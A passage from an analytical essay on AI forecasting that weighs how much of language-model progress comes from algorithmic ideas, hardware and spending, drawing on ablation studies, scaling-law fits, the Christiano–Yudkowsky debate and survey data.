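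| 1.2× | 8.8 | 1.1 years |
| 2× | 2.3 | 4.3 years |
| 10× | 0.7 | 14.3 years |

Someone who says that ten ideas are missing has therefore said very little until they give a size.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Byrnes cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys rises by 30% a year. If budgets stopped growing, better chips would take about 2.6 years to match the gain from one 2× idea. Christiano argued in 2021 that using 100 times more compute is easy when it means spending $1 million and harder at $100 million, and that at $10 billion developers would do it only for the most important tasks.

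### Measuring one idea at a time

The usual measure of m is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs compute C/f to match the performance an old method reaches with compute C, the gain is f. For example, if the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as f(C) because it may vary with C.

They measured it by ablation, starting with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an alternative, adjusting the size of the training steps each time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on ordinary web text.

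| Modern part | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position code | sine and cosine waves | 1.44× |
| Gated activation function (SwiGLU) | GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 1.17× |
| Simplified normalisation (RMSNorm) | layer normalisation | 1.09× |
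| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | other common schedules | under 1.05× |

If compute grows 5× a year, it would match the largest of these gains in less than five months and the gain from the gated activation in about five weeks. These results fit well with the view that hardware matters more than algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't directly test the two ideas that the argument starts from, ReLU and soft attention. GeLU had already replaced ReLU, and they tested attention only as part of the whole transformer. Their target was also very easy to reach. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% on the correct token, compared with around 40% for GPT-4 on OpenAI's test text. A part that does little for such a weak model could matter more in a strong one. Some parts also have benefits that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Gundlach and colleagues report that RMSNorm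 and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training noticeably more reliable.

### Whether the gains multiply

The formula also assumes that the gains are independent, so that a 2× idea and a 3× idea together are worth 6×. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by building a Retro Transformer, which reverts the activation, the normalisation, the position code and the learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33×. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

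Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the overestimate in the second comparison comes almost entirely from the same four changes. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T did, because nothing else in it fits the engine, and blaming the whole loss on the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Likewise, testing a new part by swapping the old one back into a network that engineers have tuned around the new one probably exaggerates what the new part contributes.

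However, the shortfall is much smaller in a comparison of individual training runs. The team got 1.33× by comparing lines fitted through many models of different sizes. When it compared individual runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7×. The separate gains apparently came from individual runs too, so 2.7× seems the fairer figure to compare with 3.55×.

In a second experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Better data gave a gain of 12× and better recipes 3.7×, which multiply to about 44×. But upgrading both together gave only about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year.

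Patel and Han nevertheless call the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding one number for each recipe to one for each collection explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But gains that add in test points multiply in compute only if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, whatever the recipe and data. Patel and Han also trained just one model for each combination in that part of the study, so some of the pattern could be noise.

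Released models give a rough check at larger scales. In an online argument in late 2024, one participant claimed that published improvements to the transformer since 2017 added up to well over 1,000×. Another replied that Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, used only about 5× worth of those improvements. If the rest were real and worked together, somebody should have been able to match the model with a two-hundredth of the compute, for around $300,000, but nobody had. DeepSeek-V3, released soon afterwards, achieved only a tenfold saving over Llama 3.

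If gains overlap in this way, a forecaster who multiplies the gains from separate papers will overestimate how much the missing ideas are worth and how hard they are to replace. Measured in orders of magnitude, 7.9× is about two-thirds of 21.7×. Ten 2× ideas that overlapped to the same degree would be worth about 100× instead of 1,024×, and hardware improving at 5× a year would make up for them in under three years instead of 4.3.

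### Gains that grow with scale

The assumption of a constant multiple has a more serious problem. The power law that links loss to compute usually leads down toward a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible loss. Suppose that with compute C it is

aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one.

To find the gain, set the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/f:

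aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β).

Rearranging gives (C/f)^β = (b/a)C^α, and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, the gain doesn't depend on C, and the simple formula for effective compute works. If β is larger, the new method improves faster as compute increases, so the gain rises with C. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks as C rises and can eventually become a loss. Filtering low-quality text out of the training data may be an example of this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a paper that found filtering helpful with little compute but harmful with enough of it.

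Gundlach and colleagues estimated these exponents for language models. They trained transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. The largest was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. With a floor of 1.9, the reducible losses were:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Retro Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
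- Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 give roughly the same compute multiple at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so the transformer's advantage over it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Putting the first and third lines into the formula gives a gain of about 0.00024 × C^0.28, which is 7× at 10^16 FLOP and 365× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the size of a notable training run in 2023.

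When a gain depends on scale, its size also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The 365× compares an LSTM that uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with a smaller transformer that matches it. A developer who lacks the transformer needs to know how much compute an LSTM would take to match a transformer that uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Solving the same equation for the old method's compute gives a factor of (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1), where C is now the compute of the new model. This factor is about 3,600×, ten times the first. Christiano and Yudkowsky had noticed the difference in 2021, when both said that matching an old result with a tenth of the compute was the harder feat. The next table shows how much more compute a developer needs without the transformer.

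| Compute for the modern transformer | Extra compute for an equally good LSTM | Equivalent growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 90× | 2.8 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3,300× | 5.0 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 120,000× | 7.2 years |

Hardware could still replace the idea if these lines continued, but the delay would be longer for more ambitious projects. If the multiple were constant, the delay would be the same in every row.

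### Two changes behind most of the progress

Gundlach and colleagues used their measurements to reconstruct the progress in language models up to 2023. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM, which breaks down into

352 × 3.7 × 2.6.

The 352× comes from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer. The 3.7× comes from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The remaining 2.6× covers everything whose value doesn't change with scale, that is, the four modern parts together and a gain of 2× that the team took from the literature for mixture-of-experts. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The first two account for 88% of the total. (The published figures seem to answer the catch-up question, since the second formula gives about 1,400× for the Retro Transformer, close to 352 × 3.7,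 while the first gives only about 230×.)

The better balance between parameters and training text added nothing to the model's design, so a forecaster who counts components would miss it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who had trained a model called Chinchilla, showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives this correction a benefit of 1.2× for a run of 10^20 FLOP and 3.7× for one of 1.3 × 10^22. The estimate assumes that developers followed the first recommendation and then the second, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

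The reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation, because the 2023 runs were tens of thousands of times larger than any of the team's own. Small errors in the exponents grow quickly over such a distance. When the team varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP and found a gain of more than 20,000×. Epoch AI criticised that version for extending its lines by about five orders of magnitude, and pointed out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

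The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. The team searched for a good learning rate for each design, but it found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers. Better settings might narrow the gap. But other researchers also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly reliable, but 352× is little better than a guess at the order of magnitude.

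### Progress against a moving reference

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. In an extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute, which grows in line with the historical trend. The company's algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but show a constant 2× advantage, and therefore no improvement, when compared with an ordinary transformer.

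Both measurements are correct. The exponent in the formula is 1 − α/β, where α is the scaling exponent of the reference method. The result is positive when the reference is the LSTM and zero when it is a transformer with a scaling exponent equal to β.

The example's facts may be wrong, since the gain from mixture-of-experts probably depends on scale too. Forethought cites two papers, one estimating a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20× gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates are hard to reconcile, because the higher gain is at the lower compute, but both papers found that the gain grows with scale. If it does, the 88% is probably too low.

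Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400× for a developer whose compute kept pace with the frontier, but only 155× for one that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the difference arose because the same ideas were more valuable to the developer with more compute.

Hardware and ideas are harder to treat as substitutes when an idea's value grows with compute. Forethought suggests that an idea worth 3× when someone finds it might have been worth 100× if found years later, when training runs are larger. It would also be easier to recognise by then. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat the best LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. More compute therefore helps researchers find a missing idea as well as do without it. However, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that some ideas may make small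 models slightly worse and help only very large ones, so researchers who test on small models will discard them.

### Enabling ideas

The main objection to this approach is that some ideas have no finite multiplier. Suppose the old method's loss levels off at 2.2, however much compute it uses, and the target is 2.0. No value of C solves the equation, so the compute-equivalent gain doesn't exist. Gundlach and colleagues call the function undefined in this case, since the old method would need infinite compute. If even one of the missing ideas is like this, the exchange rates above don't apply to it, and hardware alone will never reach human-level AI.

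The LSTM experiments can't rule this out. The team used the same floor of 1.9 for all three designs, which assumes that an LSTM with enough compute can match a transformer. When the team fitted the floor separately for each design, each came out close to 1.9. But according to the fitted line, an LSTM with 10^17 FLOP still has a loss of about 4.8, which is so far above the floor that it is very hard to tell a floor of 1.9 from one of 2.2.

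Patel and Han think the main contribution of much research on models was probably to make larger amounts of compute usable at all. As networks and training runs grow, gradients explode or vanish, chips run out of memory, and training becomes impractically slow. More compute can't substitute for solving these problems, because they have to be solved before the extra compute can be used. Byrnes lists other advances that he doesn't think can be expressed as efficiency gains, including training on human ratings, long reasoning before an answer, the ability to handle images as well as text, and the use of tools.

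Vanishing gradients are probably the clearest historical case. In the earlier example, each tanh layer shrank the training signal to 0.07 of its size. After 40 layers the signal would be about 10^(−46), which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Early layers would then learn nothing, even with a thousand times more compute. For that network, a better activation function looks like an enabling idea.

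But ReLU was only one of several ways to make deep networks trainable. Researchers also found better starting weights, normalisation and residual connections, and before any of these became standard, they trained deep networks one layer at a time. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky described learning to train deep networks as one big insight, while Christiano saw an accumulation of small ones from different places, with residual connections the most important. On either account, the field needed at least one of these methods, but it may not have needed ReLU. A forecaster who treats each of them as necessary will overestimate how many ideas are needed.

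This is one reason there are few clear historical cases of an enabling idea. Other candidates turn out to be replaceable with a large but finite amount of compute. A model that accepts only text can't look at a photograph, but a developer can write out the colour of every pixel as a number and train the model on that, using an enormous amount of compute. Even long reasoning, which is on Byrnes's list, can be roughly expressed as a multiple of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about 10× in pretraining compute, although each answer then takes more compute to produce. That figure depends on the tests used, and the older models might never solve a sufficiently hard problem.

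Reasoning models also show that an idea may not work without enough compute. A model that never produces a correct answer learns nothing from a verifier, and Forethought takes this as a sign that training with a verifier works badly or not at all below a certain scale. Someone who had tried it on a small model in 2018 would have measured a gain of about 1×, meaning almost no improvement.

The scarcity of clear cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can calculate a multiplier only when the old method eventually reaches the same result as the new one. If it never does, they usually publish no number. Past progress also shows only which obstacles lay between the methods of 1990 and those of today. The remaining obstacles could be different in kind, particularly if they involve learning from few examples or learning after training has ended, where using more compute on the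 same procedure has helped least.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The move from LSTMs to transformers is the best test of these arguments, because both sides have tried to use it. In the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that a crowded field leaves few large gains for a small team to find. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a single clever innovation that helped more than spending four times as much on compute. He initially excluded the transformer because he didn't think its effect had been that large.

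Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have broken this rule in the year it appeared. Christiano found savings of roughly 100× for English to German and 10× for English to French in the original paper's translation results. This surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view. But he stood by the prediction because he thought the transformer was a smaller jump than AlexNet and that jumps would keep shrinking. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size. He also thought human-level AI would need at least one more big insight, maybe two to four, and he didn't count the transformer as one.

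The 100× figure is unreliable. A reader who rechecked the same table got gains ranging from nothing to more than 300×, depending on the calculation. Every calculation had obvious problems and showed a huge unexplained difference between French and German. Later measurements on language models are more careful. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77× at 2017 compute levels, and a separate group estimated 20–50× at around 10^19 FLOP. Even the lowest of these later estimates, 20×, is five times Christiano's limit.

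Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that scaling up pre-transformer methods would probably have failed completely or levelled off, even at the size of the first GPT model. That would make the transformer an enabling idea. Another participant agreed, and pointed out that hardly anyone had built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters. He imagined a history without transformers in which OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, sees little improvement and stops.

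Christiano replied that any design tuned at one scale will work badly far beyond it, so the failure of a 2017 LSTM at a thousand times the size would show very little. He also said that by 2017 researchers were already combining LSTMs with soft attention, and he described the transformer as roughly what is left after removing the LSTM from that combination. Without the transformer, researchers would have kept improving the older design, and nobody can observe how far they would have got.

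The experiments support Christiano on one point, since the LSTM's loss kept falling along a power law throughout the range tested. The rival design that Morris mentions, which eventually matched a transformer, also suggests that other routes existed. But the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 20.5 million parameters, well short of the 100 million where the trouble is supposed to begin. A FLOP count also ignores the fact that an LSTM has to read its training text one token after another, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once, so an LSTM can't make full use of thousands of chips.

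Whether the transformer was an enabling idea then depends on how much compute is feasible. On the fitted lines, an LSTM would need about 10^31 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^26. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, closing that gap would take a little over seven years. If spending levels off and only the price of compute improves, by 30% a year, it would take more than 40. Christiano's standard for a real break was similar. He would concede the point if methods stalled at 10^25 FLOP while researchers had 10^30 available.

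## Comparing the contributions of hardware and algorithms

If an idea is worth a multiple of compute, a forecaster can compare the contributions of ideas and hardware on the same scale. People who say that hardware dominates may mean one of three things. The first is that growth in compute produced most of the improvement so far. The second is that progress would have slowed more without better hardware than without better algorithms. The third is that compute determines when researchers find ideas, so algorithmic progress is partly a result of hardware.

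One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose compute grew 100-fold over some period and better algorithms gave another factor of 10. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute accounts for two-thirds of the gain. But if chips had improved less, companies might have bought more of them, or researchers might have looked harder for efficient algorithms, and much of the gain might have come anyway. If researchers needed the extra compute to discover the better algorithms, though, neither gain would have happened without it.

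### Chip prices and spending

Growth in compute can also come from higher spending, not just better hardware. The compute in a training run equals the operations a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars spent, and better chips raise only the first.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, which is fourfold growth a year. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) says that computing speed per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, which is 1.41-fold growth a year. Dividing 4 by 1.41 implies that spending grew 2.83-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, better chips account for a quarter of the growth in training compute and higher spending for three-quarters. If chips instead improve by 30%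 a year, the figure Byrnes cites, their share falls to about a fifth.

For computing as a whole, by contrast, Douglas and Verstyuk found that the total stock of computing power in the United States grew almost entirely because prices fell, while investment changed much less. They estimated the stock by multiplying each year's investment by the computing speed a dollar bought, adding up the years and subtracting depreciation. Their finding is consistent with the result for AI if AI received a growing share of the investment. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, equalled 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

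The distinction matters for forecasts because chip prices have fallen fairly steadily for decades, whereas no company can increase its budget 2.83-fold a year for long. At that rate, a budget would grow a thousandfold in under seven years.

### Dividing the credit for past gains

The usual starting point for the accounting claim is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, but only about 231, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the information they needed: the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on one of three standard collections of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and roughly measures how many tokens a model is choosing between.

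They then fitted a formula in which the loss depends on effective parameters and effective data:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff is the real number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year, and D_eff is the real number of training tokens multiplied by a similar factor. A 2020 model therefore performs like a larger 2015 model trained on more text, and the fit determines the size of both differences. Training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of N_eff and D_eff. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

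The actual estimate was also 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient each year. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by testing how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

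Extended over 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a gain of about 22,000× from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. The logarithm of 22,000 is 4.34 and that of a million is 6, so the shares are

compute: 6 / (6 + 4.34) = 58%
algorithms: 4.34 / (6 + 4.34) = 42%.

Ho and colleagues describe the share for compute as slightly under two-thirds. Seven orders of magnitude of compute growth would bring the share closer to that, at 62%, with 38% for algorithms. If both rates are constant, the share for compute is 8.4 / (8.4 + 6), or about 58%, however long the period is. It is 43% at one end of the confidence interval and 70% at the other, so even if the estimate's assumptions are right, it doesn't establish that compute contributed more.

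The 22,000× estimate is also a long extrapolation, since no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. It counts better training data as part of algorithms, which the method can't separate from better use of the same data, and it leaves out everything after pretraining. The team separately estimated that the transformer was worth 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×, which is about a fifth of the algorithmic total in orders of magnitude. That calculation assumes the transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so it could easily miss an advantage that grows with scale.

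### Shapley attribution

Ho and colleagues also give a more lopsided result, in which scaling produced 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms 5–40%. They get this result by dividing up the fall in perplexity instead of the growth in effective compute.

Dividing a fall in perplexity between compute and algorithms is awkward because their shares depend on which is counted first. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 40, better algorithms alone would lower it to 70, and both together would lower it to 28. If compute is counted first, it removes 60 points and algorithms remove 12. If algorithms are counted first, they remove 30 points and compute removes 42.

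The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together, takes the average over every possible order:

compute: (60 + 42) / 2 = 51 points
algorithms: (30 + 12) / 2 = 21 points

The method credits compute with 71% of the 72 points and algorithms with 29%. The two factors overlap, and the method splits the overlap equally between them. This is a fair convention, but it isn't evidence of which factor was responsible.

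The actual calculation had four factors (parameters, data, and how efficiently models used each), which can be ordered in 24 ways. The table combines these factors into two. Gopher was a large language model from DeepMind.

| Comparison | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
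| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Algorithms account for a smaller share in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies increasing compute faster, not to a shortage of new ideas. GPT-2 came only a year after the 2018 transformer, so algorithms had little time to improve, but OpenAI had greatly increased the size of the model and its training set.

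The third row shows the method's main weakness. The formula makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date, so the step from an LSTM to a transformer counts as two average years of progress. The fitted formula would have divided the credit the same way if nobody had invented the transformer and the 2018 model had been an LSTM of the same size. The table is therefore evidence about the balance between scaling and average algorithmic progress, but not about how much any particular idea contributed.

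Scaling doesn't always contribute so much more than algorithms. Ho and colleagues report that a similar study of image recognition attributed 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

### Why estimates of the algorithmic rate differ

All these shares depend on how fast algorithms have improved, and later estimates of that rate range from almost no improvement to a factor of tens per year.

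Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the 2024 formula treats every developer in a given year as having equally good algorithms. In practice, companies probably decide how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fitted formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect on loss to the data, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with better algorithms might outperform its competitors with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more, in which case the formula would overestimate algorithmic progress.

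The error could be large. Whitfill simulated data with true progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithmic quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill considers the direction of the error hard to know, but one clue suggests that the 2024 study overestimates progress. The exponent β, which controls how much more data helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and only about 0.04 in the study. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of time divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and gives no corrected rate. Dividing the study's overall rate by nine would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

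The full ninefold correction is probably too large. In Whitfill's simplified model, the loss falls only because datasets grow and time passes. If the exponent were 0.37, datasets growing by just 12% a year would explain the entire fall, leaving no contribution from algorithms. Training sets grew much faster than that, so some of the gap between the two exponents must have another cause. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

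*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability by test results instead of perplexity. Most tests stop being useful within a year or two, because the best models score near the top, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that one number could describe each model's capability and another each test's difficulty, and chose the numbers that best fit the scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

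To find the algorithmic rate, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They measured k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

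e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Because k appears in an exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated rate. The first two generations of Llama models gave k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply rates of 5× and 4×. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies 20×. A lower k means that compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms. Each k came from only four models, and the team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different. Including the uncertainty in each generation, the rates range from 1× to 50×.

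The choice of performance target can affect estimates of algorithmic progress as much as the choice of formula. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months. These rates imply efficiency gains of about 3× and 250,000× a year. A record often comes from a developer that spent heavily to be first, and the next model to match it may need far less compute.

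MIRI's estimate of 16–60× is meant to measure this kind of catching up. For each level on a general index of capability, its researcher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The slopes ranged from 2× a year to nearly 30,000× a year, and the steepest line covered seven months. The median slope was 16×, and a weighted average was 60×. A critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which he thought had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic conceded the point but still distrusted the method. His own forecast was that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall thirteenfold over the following year.

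Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can learn from the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT while using 3% of the compute. DistilBERT learned from BERT, so BERT had to be trained first. This kind of saving shows how little compute competitors need to copy a result, but it is weak evidence of how much further the leader could go with the same compute.

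Epoch AI's best guess from all the evidence is that algorithms and data together improve about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This estimate includes gains from training after pretraining, which the 2024 study excludes. As a measure of new ideas, 10× looks high. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought about a millionfold gain, although the two designs aren't very different. Better data probably explains part of the gain. Another part may come from some ideas being worth more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

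Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher, not the market, decides how much compute each method gets. They also give lower rates of progress. Patel and Han found 1.57× a year for data and model recipes together, and Epoch AI derives 2.23× a year from an early version of the Gundlach study. But both studies used very small models, so if gains grow with scale, the true rate at the frontier would be higher.

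The next table shows how the credit would divide at each rate if compute grew fourfold a year and chip performance per dollar doubled every two years.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain a year | Algorithms and data | Spending | Better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), slowed ninefold | 1.1× | 7% | 69% | 23% |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.6× | 25% | 57% | 19% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7× | 42% | 44% | 15% |
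| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 62% | 28% | 9% |
| MIRI, median for catching up | 16× | 67% | 25% | 8% |

Algorithms contributed more than compute if they improved by more than fourfold a year, and the estimates fall on both sides of that rate. The result for chips is much firmer. Chips account for less than a quarter of the gain in every row, and algorithms contributed well over twice as much as chips in every row but the first two. In accounting terms, compute may have contributed more than algorithms during the deep learning era, but better hardware almost certainly did not.

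### If hardware or algorithms had improved less

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is the best-known attempt to ask the counterfactual question directly. It asked researchers to imagine that one input had been scarcer over the previous decade and to say how much less progress AI would have made. Each person answered three of the five questions, chosen at random. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 of them, or about 21%, replied.

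| Imagined change over the previous decade | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 71 | 40% |
| Half the funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half the research effort | 71 | 30% |

The median answers for hardware and algorithms are the same, so they don't support the claim that hardware mattered more. They are also hard to reconcile with any simple division of credit. A researcher who credited hardware with 60% of progress and algorithms with 40% should expect to lose 30% of progress if hardware advances were halved and 20% if algorithmic advances were halved. Those losses add up to 50%, but the median answers add up to 100%.

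One explanation is that respondents thought hardware and algorithms needed each other. If neither is useful without the other, halving progress in either one could halve overall progress. Another is that respondents answered quickly. They were invited to picture slower algorithmic progress as insights coming half as often, which makes 50% the obvious answer.

The respondents' answer about hardware is surprisingly large. If hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the same money would have bought a quarter as much compute, a loss of two doublings. Douglas and Verstyuk quote research in which training compute doubled every 18 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards, which implies nearly 15 doublings in the decade before the survey. Someone who believed that compute explained all progress, and that budgets would have stayed the same, should have expected to lose only about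 14% of that progress. The respondents either thought cheap hardware did more than multiply compute or weren't thinking in these terms.

AI Impacts also left each respondent to define progress in AI capabilities. The survey ran in May and June 2016, before the transformer was introduced and before companies began spending very large sums on training, so it is weak evidence about the years since.

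Researchers can partly test the counterfactual by running new algorithms on old hardware, or old algorithms on new hardware. Ho and colleagues describe such a test with programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. In that field, algorithms and hardware contributed about equally to progress over two decades.

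Nobody has run the full test on neural networks, but people have run partial versions. Ho and colleagues report that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits and cut its errors by 60% using modern training techniques, while keeping the network its original size. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute and scored substantially higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. Progress would clearly have continued even if training runs had stayed the size of GPT-3's.

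How much it would have slowed is less clear. OpenAI built the small model after years of work on much larger ones, which may have supplied training data and shown which methods were worth using. If all compute had stopped growing in 2020, the company might never have found those methods.

### Compute as an input to research

Researchers have long made this causal claim. The blog post *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017) reports the view of someone at a leading industry laboratory that progress was limited almost entirely by hardware and data. This person thought that the researchers of the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have reached roughly the same point within ten to twenty years. If so, most of the six decades it actually took were spent waiting for better machines and more data.

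The researcher's example was backpropagation, the method of calculating the gradient layer by layer, which people knew decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. This is good evidence that hardware determines when an idea starts to matter, but it counts against the stronger claim that hardware determines when people find ideas.

Douglas and Verstyuk treat the question as one about production. Their formula for research output is

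Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a measure of productivity. The exponents come from economic theory, which says that in a competitive industry each input's exponent equals its share of income. In US research and development organisations, pay accounts for about 80% of the value produced, leaving 20% for equipment.

Under Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, doubling compute multiplies output by 2^0.2, a 15% increase, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. Over ten years, compute doubles five times, a 32-fold increase, which doubles output (32^0.2 = 2). This matches the long-run growth of papers and patents in the field, which have doubled about every ten years, although any growth in the number of researchers should have raised output further. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law, the regular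 doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has been the dominant factor. In their formula, each percentage increase in the number of researchers has four times the effect of the same increase in compute, but compute has grown far more.

Test results have improved faster than the number of papers has grown. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset doubled about every two and a half to three years. Their formula assumes that AI uses a fixed share of all computing power, but they suggest that this share grew. If the compute available to AI research had doubled every six months, as training compute did, the formula would give a doubling time of two and a half years for the index.

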